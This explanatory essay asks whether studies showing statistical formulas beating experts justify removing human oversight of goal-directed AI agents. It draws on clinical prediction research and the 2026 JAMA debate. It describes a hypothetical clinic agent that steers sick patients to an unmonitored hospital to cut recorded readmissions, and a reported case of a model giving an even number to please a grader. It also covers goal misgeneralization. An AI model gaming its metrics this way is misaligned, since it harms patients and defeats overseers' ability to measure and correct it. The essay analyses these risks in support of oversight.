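# Why evidence about static predictors may not transfer to goal-directed AI agents

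## What inference runs from prediction studies to removing human oversight?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' predictions of what will happen to a person with those of simple statistical formulas applied to facts about the case. The formulas have mostly done at least as well as the experts, and experts allowed to override a formula have often made its predictions worse. Newer experiments with artificial intelligence show something similar. Some people now conclude from these results that human checks on advanced AI do more harm than good, but whether that follows depends a good deal on what kind of system the humans are checking.

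### A parole score and a clinic agent

A *static predictor* is a fixed rule that turns data about a case into a prediction and does nothing else. A parole score is one example. In an illustration with invented weights and figures, a clerk reads a prisoner's file, gives two points for a first arrest before the age of 18 and one for each earlier conviction, and subtracts one for a steady job before prison. A table turns the total into a probability based on past prisoners with the same total. Of those with seven points, perhaps 60 percent committed another offence within three years. The parole board receives the total, but if it ignores the number, that doesn't change how the next prisoner is scored.

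Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to run follow-up care for patients who have gone home after treatment. The system can read records, send messages, book appointments, order blood tests and renew prescriptions, and the managers have told it to keep patients from returning to hospital. When one patient doesn't answer her messages, the system could phone her, try her daughter, bring her appointment forward or close her case. It chooses based on what it expects each action to lead to, and if phone calls stopped getting results, it would try something else. Such a system is an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions for their expected effects and would choose differently if those effects changed. Showing that a real system meets this definition takes a more formal test. Parts of this job are already automated. The company Doctronic has a chatbot that renews prescriptions, which STAT's *Medical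 AI safety research must be ramped up now* contrasts with older decision-support tools, where a human checks the outputs, at least in theory.

An agent's *objective* is the outcome or score that its behaviour serves to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it. The clinic's managers want healthy patients, but training might have left the agent with a slightly different objective, such as a low count of recorded readmissions. It could lower that count by steering sick patients towards a hospital whose records the clinic never sees. An agent is *misaligned* when its objective differs from what its developers or users want. The parole score has no objective, so it cannot be misaligned in this sense, even if it is biased, out of date or wrong.

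*Override* and *oversight* are also easy to confuse. An override happens when a person replaces a system's output in a single case. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who looks at a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Skipping the biopsy would be an override. Oversight includes overrides and all the other ways people watch, correct, restrict or stop a system. Staff at the clinic could read the agent's message logs, limit which drugs it may renew, test it on invented patients or switch it off without reversing a decision about a particular patient.

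The *human benchmark* comes last. It is the performance of human experts on the same task, used as the standard a system must beat. It already appears in draft law. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that one model bill for US states would grant an AI provider a full licence once it performs as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

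### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the inference looks like this:

1. In many prediction tasks, statistical formulas match or beat human experts.
2. When humans override the formulas, accuracy usually falls.
3. Advanced AI systems now beat human experts at a growing number of tasks.
4. So human oversight of advanced AI systems lowers performance, and people should remove it.

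The first three steps are plausible, and simple arithmetic shows why the second should hold more strongly as systems improve. For example, a reviewer might catch half of a system's errors but also wrongly reverse 5 percent of its correct answers. If the system gets 200 cases in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer corrects 100 errors and introduces 40, so the total falls from 200 to 140. If the system gets only one case in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer corrects half an error on average and introduces about 50. In general, review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* is the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly reverses. As *e* shrinks, review reduces errors only if the reviewer almost never reverses a correct answer.

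People confuse two different conclusions drawn from prediction studies. The modest conclusion is that experts should stop routinely overriding a system in narrow prediction tasks where it has consistently been more accurate than they are. A parole board that accepted this would not override the risk score in ordinary cases, but it would still decide which score to use, how much risk of reoffending is too much, when to audit the score and when to stop using it. The strong conclusion is that people should remove oversight from systems that act. For an agent that prescribes drugs at a clinic, this would mean that nobody reads its logs, limits its prescriptions or stands ready to shut it down.

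The dispute is about the strong conclusion. A person can fully accept the modest one, even for parole decisions, and still want extensive oversight of an agent at a clinic. There are also many positions in between. For instance, a hospital might stop requiring approval for each prescription an agent writes but keep the audits and the off switch.

### The JAMA essay

The best-known recent argument of this kind takes a middle position. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. They argue that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a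 patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Their most relevant claim here is that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, putting people "in (or on) the loop" to correct its errors is likely to make results worse.

People who argue for removing human oversight now have more evidence than the old studies of formulas. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reviews much of it. OpenAI's model o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9 percent. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's system AMIE favourably 97 percent of the time for eliciting the patient's complaint, against 50 percent for human doctors. A Microsoft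 system reached the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, though those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The article also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human improved results when the human was the better performer and worsened them when the AI was. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 scored 76 percent.

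The essay gives two explanations for the drag. People tend to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts distrust it most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills they would need to check it, a decline researchers have already documented among endoscopists. The essay predicts that by 2030 autonomous AI will probably be ready for real-world use on cognitive medical tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows".

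Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases, as the authors acknowledge. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Eric Topol's objection on X that without studies in real-world medicine the case for AI over doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel answers that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds such studies back. There are some exceptions. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. That trial comes closer than a diagnosis quiz to testing a system that acts on patients, but it covers only one drug and one easily measured goal.

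Two of the four authors also stand to gain if the prediction comes true. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who thinks the essay's central claim is entirely possible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, the authors' financial interest is a reason to examine closely how they chose their evidence, including their decision to set aside an 83-study meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI. They set it aside because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair complaint, but newer models have since replaced several of the ones they rely on too.

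### What the doctors answered

In June 2026, before the essay came out, the AMA had taken the opposite position, adopting policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and insist on physician oversight wherever it is used in patient care. After the essay appeared, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. He criticised the evidence more directly in comments to WIRED, relayed by IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), saying that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some even contradict the essay's conclusion.

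The chest-pain question is a weak argument, because patients' current preferences are little evidence of which treatment works better. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework from the same month as the essay, is more careful. It does not try to preserve every task doctors now perform, but it reserves for them clinical judgment, accountability and the duty to intervene when technology fails an individual patient. The essay conflicts with the framework on that last duty, because it predicts that intervening in individual cases will make care worse. Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, hold that clinicians must continue to accept risk and take responsibility for outcomes however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

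Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI in medicine the essay criticises, grants a good deal. Given a "curated set of facts", he agrees, AI will often do better than doctors, and doctors may get in the way. He doubts that real patients supply such facts unaided, and thinks physicians bring other things to the encounter that patients will go on valuing. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply, which appears in Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, points to a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI chatted with each patient online and recommended treatment; physicians then saw the patient, with the AI's advice available to them, and their own recommendations were worse. This is good evidence against the idea that AI wins only on tidy written cases. It is still evidence about the quality of recommendations, and Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, explains why that may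 not be enough. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI support tool improved the way clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans without changing how often treatment failed. (The tool was assisting clinicians, so the trial does not test AI working alone.)

### Which conclusion the authors draw

Emanuel and his co-authors go further than the modest conclusion. Prescribing a drug and managing diabetes are actions taken on a patient, and a person "on" the loop usually monitors a system and steps in when needed, which is already more than approving outputs one at a time. The reply to Wachter makes an even broader claim, that "keeping the physician in the loop will produce more harm than good", and compares this with letting people drive when driverless cars would kill fewer of them. Taking the driver out of a car removes the person who can override it from moment to moment, but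 the company can still monitor its fleet and a regulator can still order the cars off the road.

They do not draw the strong conclusion. Emanuel told Southwick that regulatory approval, liability and payment all have to be settled before AI spreads widely through medicine, that the systems will inevitably make mistakes, and that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a cyberattack takes the computers down. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The title of a follow-up article, Emanuel and Baker-Butler's *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026), limits the claim to "some medical tasks". Their argument is also about medicine, so using it to justify leaving advanced AI in general unsupervised requires further steps that they do not supply.

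### Where the inference could break

Those remaining steps could fail in several places. The older studies scored predictions about cases, which may be too small a part of what an agent does. An agent may differ from a formula in ways that matter for safety because it acts to get something. "Advanced AI" in the third premise covers both a model that answers a question about a written case and a model with access to a clinic's prescriptions, and a high score in the first role may be weak evidence of what the system would aim at in the second. The evidence in the second premise is about overrides, but the conclusion is about oversight, some of which may serve purposes that accuracy does not measure. The calculation that a reviewer does harm by spoiling good answers also depends on treating every error as equally bad and assuming that the system makes none of them on purpose.

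## What did the studies of statistical prediction measure?

The earliest known comparison between experts and a formula took place in Illinois prisons in the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the state parole board to predict which men would commit further crimes after release. He chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence, earlier offences and past employment, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

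Prison psychiatrists, two of them by Recht's account, had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. The first was right 85 percent of the time when predicting that a man would not violate parole, and 30 percent of the time when predicting that he would. The second was right 80 and 51 percent of the time. Burgess's rule, which was based on whether a man had at least ten favourable factors, was right 86 and 51 percent of the time and made a prediction for every man.

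Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes the study differently. It gives the sample as 3,000 men and traces the figure of 1,000, which Recht uses, to an error in an earlier book. It also reports that three psychiatrists took part, and that they were slightly better than the formula at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, a sum that a clerk could do compared well with trained psychiatrists.

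### From one parole board to 136 studies

The psychologist Paul Meehl published that earlier book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in 1954. There were about 20 such comparisons by then. Meehl credited one result to the clinicians, but later critics corrected it, and with that correction the formula did at least as well as the experts in every comparison.

Two early studies compared the accuracy of experts' predictions with that of an equation or a scale. In 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from a student's high school record and an aptitude score. The counsellors had this information too, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. In 1941, Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients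 with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists did so for 52 percent. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character, so the scale's advantage came from how it combined information rather than from harder facts than the doctors had.

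Grove and Meehl later gathered every study they could find that compared formulas with clinicians in predicting health or human behaviour. They required that both methods predict the same cases, and they left out studies in which clinicians could skip the hard ones. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, and in most studies it had less. Grove and Meehl counted a method as better only if its lead was about as large as 60 percent correct against 50. Of the 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were close to a tie and 8 favoured the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and her co-authors compiled 48 predictions and found similar results. The statistical method did better in 52 percent of them, the clinicians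 did better in 10 percent, and the two performed comparably in 38 percent.

The rule against skipping cases made the comparison fair, but it also means these studies provide little evidence about a person who leaves most outputs alone and steps in only when something looks wrong.

### Why scoring by the average favours a formula

Recht argues that the result should not surprise anyone, because the way researchers scored the predictions nearly determined which method would do better. His derivation has four steps.

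1. Take *N* people. For each one, a forecaster sees some data *x* and gives a prediction *p* between 0 and 1. The outcome *y* is then 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), which everyone agrees on in advance, gives the penalty for each prediction, and the forecaster's result is the average penalty.
2. Put people with identical data into the same group. A forecaster who has only the data must give everyone in a group the same prediction, *p*ₓ. Let *n*ₓ be the number of people in the group and *q*ₓ the share of them for whom the event happened.
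3. Rewrite the average penalty as a sum over groups:

   average = Σ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [*q*ₓ × *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) × *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

4. Each bracket contains only that group's own prediction, so the forecaster can minimise the brackets one at a time. Once the scoring function is in place, the best *p*ₓ depends on *q*ₓ and on nothing else about the people in the group.

A common choice for *S* is the Brier score, the squared gap between prediction and outcome, (*p* − *y*)². Suppose ten prisoners have identical files and three reoffend. If the forecaster gives all ten the same probability *p*, the average penalty is 0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*², which simplifies to (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21. The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the group's reoffending rate. A forecaster who says 50 percent for everyone gets 0.25.

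Now suppose a psychiatrist, on a hunch, gives three of the ten a 90 percent chance of reoffending and the other seven 10 percent. If two of his three picks are right, his penalty is 0.17 and he beats the formula. If only one is right, it is 0.33. If he picks at random, it averages about 0.35. Distinguishing between people helps only when he has real information about them, and it adds heavily to his penalty when he doesn't.

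Nobody knows *q*ₓ in advance, so a formula uses the rate among past cases, which works as long as new cases resemble old ones. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the general point that the measure of success people choose determines which procedure is best. If the measure is an average over many cases, the best procedure is a statistical one.

Recht overstates slightly when he concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". The derivation sets a limit on what anyone can achieve with the same data. A clinician whose hunches happened to match the group rates would also reach that limit, and a badly built formula would fall short of it. It took experiments to show that real experts fall further short than crude formulas do. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, by Bishop and Trout, describes some of the most striking experiments. Lewis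 Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to diagnose patients from a personality test, then built a formula to imitate each psychologist. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more reliable than the psychologist it imitated. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave the facts random weights, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, and their formulas still beat the experts. Choosing the right facts apparently matters most, and the knowledge of which facts to choose often comes from experts, as it did for Burgess's 21 factors.

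### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known version of the obvious objection to statistical prediction. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the prediction to nearly zero, while the table's prediction stays at 90 percent because it doesn't account for injuries.

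Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he said someone should keep count of how often they are right. When a clinician says that a case is different, it makes sense to check her record on earlier cases where she said the same. If that record is worse than the table's, she should follow the table. In the example of the ten prisoners, her record would show whether she usually gets two of her three picks right or only one.

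Bail judges provide a nearly direct test, because many of them receive a recommendation from an algorithm and can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The paper also found that the other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes evidence that the better judges may be using relevant information that the algorithm doesn't have. That evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from just 62 judges.

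A court that took these results seriously might still let judges override the algorithm. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as reasons to do so, and adds that accuracy may not be a judicial system's most important goal. Both reasons are broadly "broken leg" cases, in which the judge knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't take into account. But most judges seem to see such cases where there are none.

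The effect of accurate scores in court is also unclear. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises two field studies. When Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing, public safety did not improve as the designers had expected. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, giving judges the score had little effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Someone who wants to abolish overrides could argue that judges' discretion kept a good tool from helping. The courts may also have needed something other than better predictions.

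### People working with newer AI

In most experiments on people and AI, the system suggests an answer and the person makes the final choice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

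When the person was stronger alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was stronger alone, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One group of researchers ran the same design on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, that supports the JAMA essay's prediction about overrides.

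Studies of newer systems show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The human checks on the automated pipeline were small, and those 171 results may not be typical of the rest.

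A serious objection to these experiments is that most participants never learned their own track record, which is what Meehl wanted to consult when judging a clinician. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human–AI combination fell 0.31 short of the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone, by about 0.3, though that estimate is uncertain. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Still,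 a hospital that wants useful overrides should probably show its doctors how their past overrides turned out before it decides to ban overrides.

Vaccaro and her co-authors also limit what their 2024 result means in practice. They write that using the better performer alone, whether human or AI, would have been best on the kinds of performance the researchers measured. They add that it can be right to compare human-AI teams with people alone where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, or where an AI does not align with human values. People who argue for removing oversight tend to leave out that exception, although it is what worries people who want to keep oversight.

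### What the studies held fixed

Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, data that a formula could use, and experts who had the same information as the formula. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he spent decades correcting readers who believed he wanted to get rid of them. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that hospitals may use a risk score for decades even though such scores lose their value within years.

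The studies also had conditions that nobody needed to state, because no formula could have changed them. The table applies all these conditions to the clinic agent from the previous section.

| What stayed fixed | With a parole score | Can the clinic agent break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes | Each man either violated parole or didn't | Yes. It writes its own messages and chooses among countless sequences of actions |
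| Agreed data | The researcher chose the factors in advance | Yes. It decides which records to open and what to ask patients |
| Scoring by the average | Researchers counted correct predictions across all the men | No, because people choose the measure, but an average reveals less when one action affects many later cases |
| No influence on the cases or the scoring | Adding up points changed neither the man nor the record of what he did | Yes. It can change a patient's treatment, and it can send patients where nobody will record a readmission |
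| Bounded harm from each error | A wrong prediction added one miss to the count | Yes. One mistaken policy on renewing prescriptions could reach every patient |
| A person decides what to do | The parole board read the score and then ruled | Yes, wherever it has permission to act without approval |

The parole score doesn't meet these conditions perfectly either. Courts use risk scores to decide whom to detain, and a judge who detains a man never learns what he would have done if free. Angelova and her co-authors had to develop new statistical methods to deal with that gap. A wrong prediction can also end in a murder, which counts as only one miss in a study. But the people who use the score, not the score itself, decide whom to detain, and they can stop using it.

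Of the six conditions, the one about influence matters most here. In Wittman's comparison of psychiatric staff with a 30-item scale, the staff predicted how patients would respond to electroshock, and a staff meeting later judged how well the treatment had worked. Grove and Meehl infer that these outcome ratings were probably contaminated in a way that raised the psychiatrists' score. The psychiatrists need not have cheated, but unlike the scale, they were able to influence the result. An AI agent that can affect how people measure its work is in the same position as the psychiatrists.

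Influence over cases also changes how researchers can run a test. With a static predictor, they can apply the formula to old files and compare its predictions with what happened. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to decide how much human review an AI agent needs, shows when this method stops working. If a reviewer only accepts or rejects finished work, researchers can replay saved runs to compare review policies. If stepping in changes what the agent does next, they have to run the agent again or simulate it. The paper's own test used the easier setting, in which agents audited patient records and returned one of four verdicts. Even there, average accuracy was a poor guide to how much review an agent needed. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent, but to reach a target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent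 of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's.

Critics told Grove and Meehl that clinicians want to change behaviour as well as predict it. They replied that anyone who chooses a treatment is relying on a prediction that it will make a good outcome more likely. That is correct, but most formulas make a different kind of prediction. The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) endorses the legal scholar Sonja Starr's point that a man's risk of reoffending under current conditions is not the same as his risk as a function of the sentence he receives. A parole score estimates the risk under current conditions, but a system that picks sentences or prescriptions needs to predict how the outcome depends on which one it picks.

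### The reply from breadth

Defenders of the wider inference can point to the range of fields in which the finding has held, including medical diagnosis, psychiatric prognosis, parole, pilot training and corporate bankruptcy. Bishop and Trout add a formula that predicts the auction price of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters do. The eight studies in which clinicians predicted better than the formula had no obvious feature in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how well clinicians did. For seventy years people have expected the next field to be the exception, and they have usually been wrong. Grove and Meehl note that a formula may lose some accuracy when it is moved to a new clinic, but that the doctors there also trained somewhere else.

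This is a good reason to expect the same result in other fields with the same set-up. If someone builds a formula to predict which of the clinic's patients will return to hospital, it will probably do at least as well as the staff. Some of the finding should also apply to agents, because part of it is about how people make judgments. People who see exceptions to a formula where there are none would probably do the same with an agent's work, and a reviewer who second-guesses each of the agent's diagnoses may well make them worse.

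The formula played nearly the same role in all the studies, even though they covered very different fields. The 2024 meta-analysis provides a hint that the role could matter. Combining people with AI reduced performance on tasks with a fixed set of options, but not on tasks where they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That difference may have arisen only because AI had less of a lead over people on creative work, as it did in the 2026 update. Grove and Meehl's 136 studies provide no evidence about whether it matters that a system can alter its cases, influence its own score or act without anyone's approval, because none of their formulas could do any of those things.

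## What separates a goal-directed agent from a fixed formula?

A faulty thermometer can change a patient's treatment if a nurse believes its reading, but the thermometer isn't an agent. The clinic agent is different because the effects of its actions help explain why it takes them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test. Researchers change how a system's actions affect the world, let the system learn about the change, and check whether it then acts differently, as an agent would.

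A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse and the cheese

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up on the side it aimed for, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that aims right can succeed by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

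P(cheese) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, so that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A mouse that keeps aiming right succeeds 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30 percent of the time, but if it learns about the move and aims left, it succeeds 70 percent of the time again.

Changing the ice has a similar effect. If the cheese is back on the right but *p* falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so it does best by aiming away from the cheese. The formula above equals ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so aiming right is better whenever *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. If a mouse follows this rule across many combinations of ice and cheese, the best explanation is that it is trying to get the cheese.

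The mouse must be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same squares repeatedly, always with the new arrangement, until its behaviour settles. If someone secretly moved the cheese once, even a very clever mouse would go the wrong way.

Researchers can also use the test to distinguish an agent's objective from its means. Suppose the experimenters start handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. If it stops adjusting, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Similarly, if the clinic's managers found the agent steering sick patients towards a hospital whose records they never see, they could start counting readmissions there too and tell the agent. If the steering stopped, its purpose was probably to lower the count. If it continued, the agent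 might have a better reason for it, such as better care at the other hospital.

### A parole table and a thermostat

The parole table from the first section gives a man with seven points a 60 percent chance of reoffending. Suppose the parole board used to keep such men in prison, but now releases them with a job and somewhere to live, and far fewer of them reoffend. A score of seven now has a very different effect, but the table still gives 60 percent, so it fails the test however accurate it used to be. The figure would stay the same even if every clerk and board member knew about the new policy, because the table has no way to take the change into account.

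A thermostat is a harder case, because it seems to have a goal. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so on its own it isn't an agent. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known what it would control, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together.

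Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained with *reinforcement learning*. A program tries actions and receives a score for the results, and the training process adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers usually freeze the program after training. If the world then changes, the frozen program generally behaves as before, although training in the changed world would have produced a different program. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

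The test does not draw a clean line between formulas and agents, because people create formulas. Suppose Ernest Burgess, who built the Illinois parole rule, had wanted to reduce crime and had learned that the board was sending high-risk men to a training programme that worked. He could have redesigned his rule to pick out the men whom the programme helped most, so Burgess and his rule together pass the test.

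Burgess's rule still differs from a trained program in important ways. Burgess did all the adapting himself. The board could ask him what he was trying to achieve, and anyone could read the 21 factors in the finished rule. In reinforcement learning, nobody decides on each change, because the training process repeatedly reinforces whatever scored well. Levine writes that even the engineers often cannot understand how the resulting system thinks, except by reading the text it writes while reasoning. They may not know what the program learned to aim for, even though they know how they scored it.

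The two processes also use different information. Burgess worked from the records of men who had already left prison, and his rule had no influence on what those men did. No factor could earn its place because of something the rule had caused. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, selects a program for the results of its actions. (Some researchers want to avoid this through *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of a system's outputs never influence which system is selected.)

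Kenton and colleagues add that the result of their test depends on which variables researchers include. People can base that choice on the question they want to answer rather than on taste. A hospital deciding how often to audit a system needs to know whether the running system will change its behaviour between audits. If the hospital wants to know what the system is aiming for, it should also look at how the system was trained.

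### Adapting without retraining

Agents built on language models only partly fit this account of frozen programs. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay the same while people use it. But before choosing each action, the model reads what has happened so far in the task, including the results of its earlier actions. If the clinic agent has sent a patient three messages without getting a reply, it can respond by phoning her daughter instead.

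A language model can often respond usefully to events that nobody planned for, although a frozen model is still a fixed rule for turning text into more text, and a sceptic could call it just a longer table. An automated phone menu also does something different when a caller doesn't press a key, but it has only the branches its designers wrote. If the clinic's staff tell a language model that the phone lines are down in one district, or that the clinic now pays for taxis, it can often use that information. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test for agency because researchers can tell them that their actions will have different effects. Researchers can now do the same with language models.

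In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a seemingly stray block of data showing that a grading program would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The block changed only the apparent consequences of the answer, not the model's weights. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it is not evidence of how often models do this.

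An agent needs a lot of knowledge to adapt well to many different changes. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise, and illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drug A cures 80 percent of patients who have some hidden factor and 20 percent of those who don't, while drug B always cures half. The experimenters choose the share α of patients with the factor and tell the agent its value. Drug A is the better choice when 0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) > 0.5, which means α > 0.5. An agent that waited until α reached 0.75 to switch to drug A would be acting as if the drug cured only 60 percent of patients with the factor.

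The point at which the agent switches therefore shows what effect it expects the drug to have. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has a known goal and responds almost optimally to enough such changes, an observer can nearly always work out from its choices how the relevant parts of its environment affect one another. The theorem covers only simple settings, in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its score. Even so, it shows that such an agent needs knowledge of cause and effect that isn't in a parole table, which contains only past reoffending rates.

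### How training produces objectives nobody chose

The simplest way to give a system the wrong objective is to reward the wrong thing. Levine's example is a recommender, a program that chooses what to show each user of a platform. Its developers want it to benefit users, but they never define "benefit" and measure success by how much time users spend on the platform. Content that leaves users angry, anxious or misinformed will score well if it keeps their attention. Time on the platform is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. The clinic's count of recorded readmissions is another.

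A system can also learn the wrong objective even when the reward is correct. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Nobody could have detected the problem from its training score, because running right always led to the coin. The two goals lead to different behavior only when someone puts the coin somewhere else, as the experimenters did with the mouse's cheese.

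Static predictors rely on proxies too. Højmark and colleagues describe a pneumonia-detection program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Such a program could make serious mistakes at a new hospital, but it wouldn't send patients to a particular hospital to make its predictions come true. An agent that has learned to pursue a proxy would have a reason to act that way, like the clinic agent that steers sick patients elsewhere.

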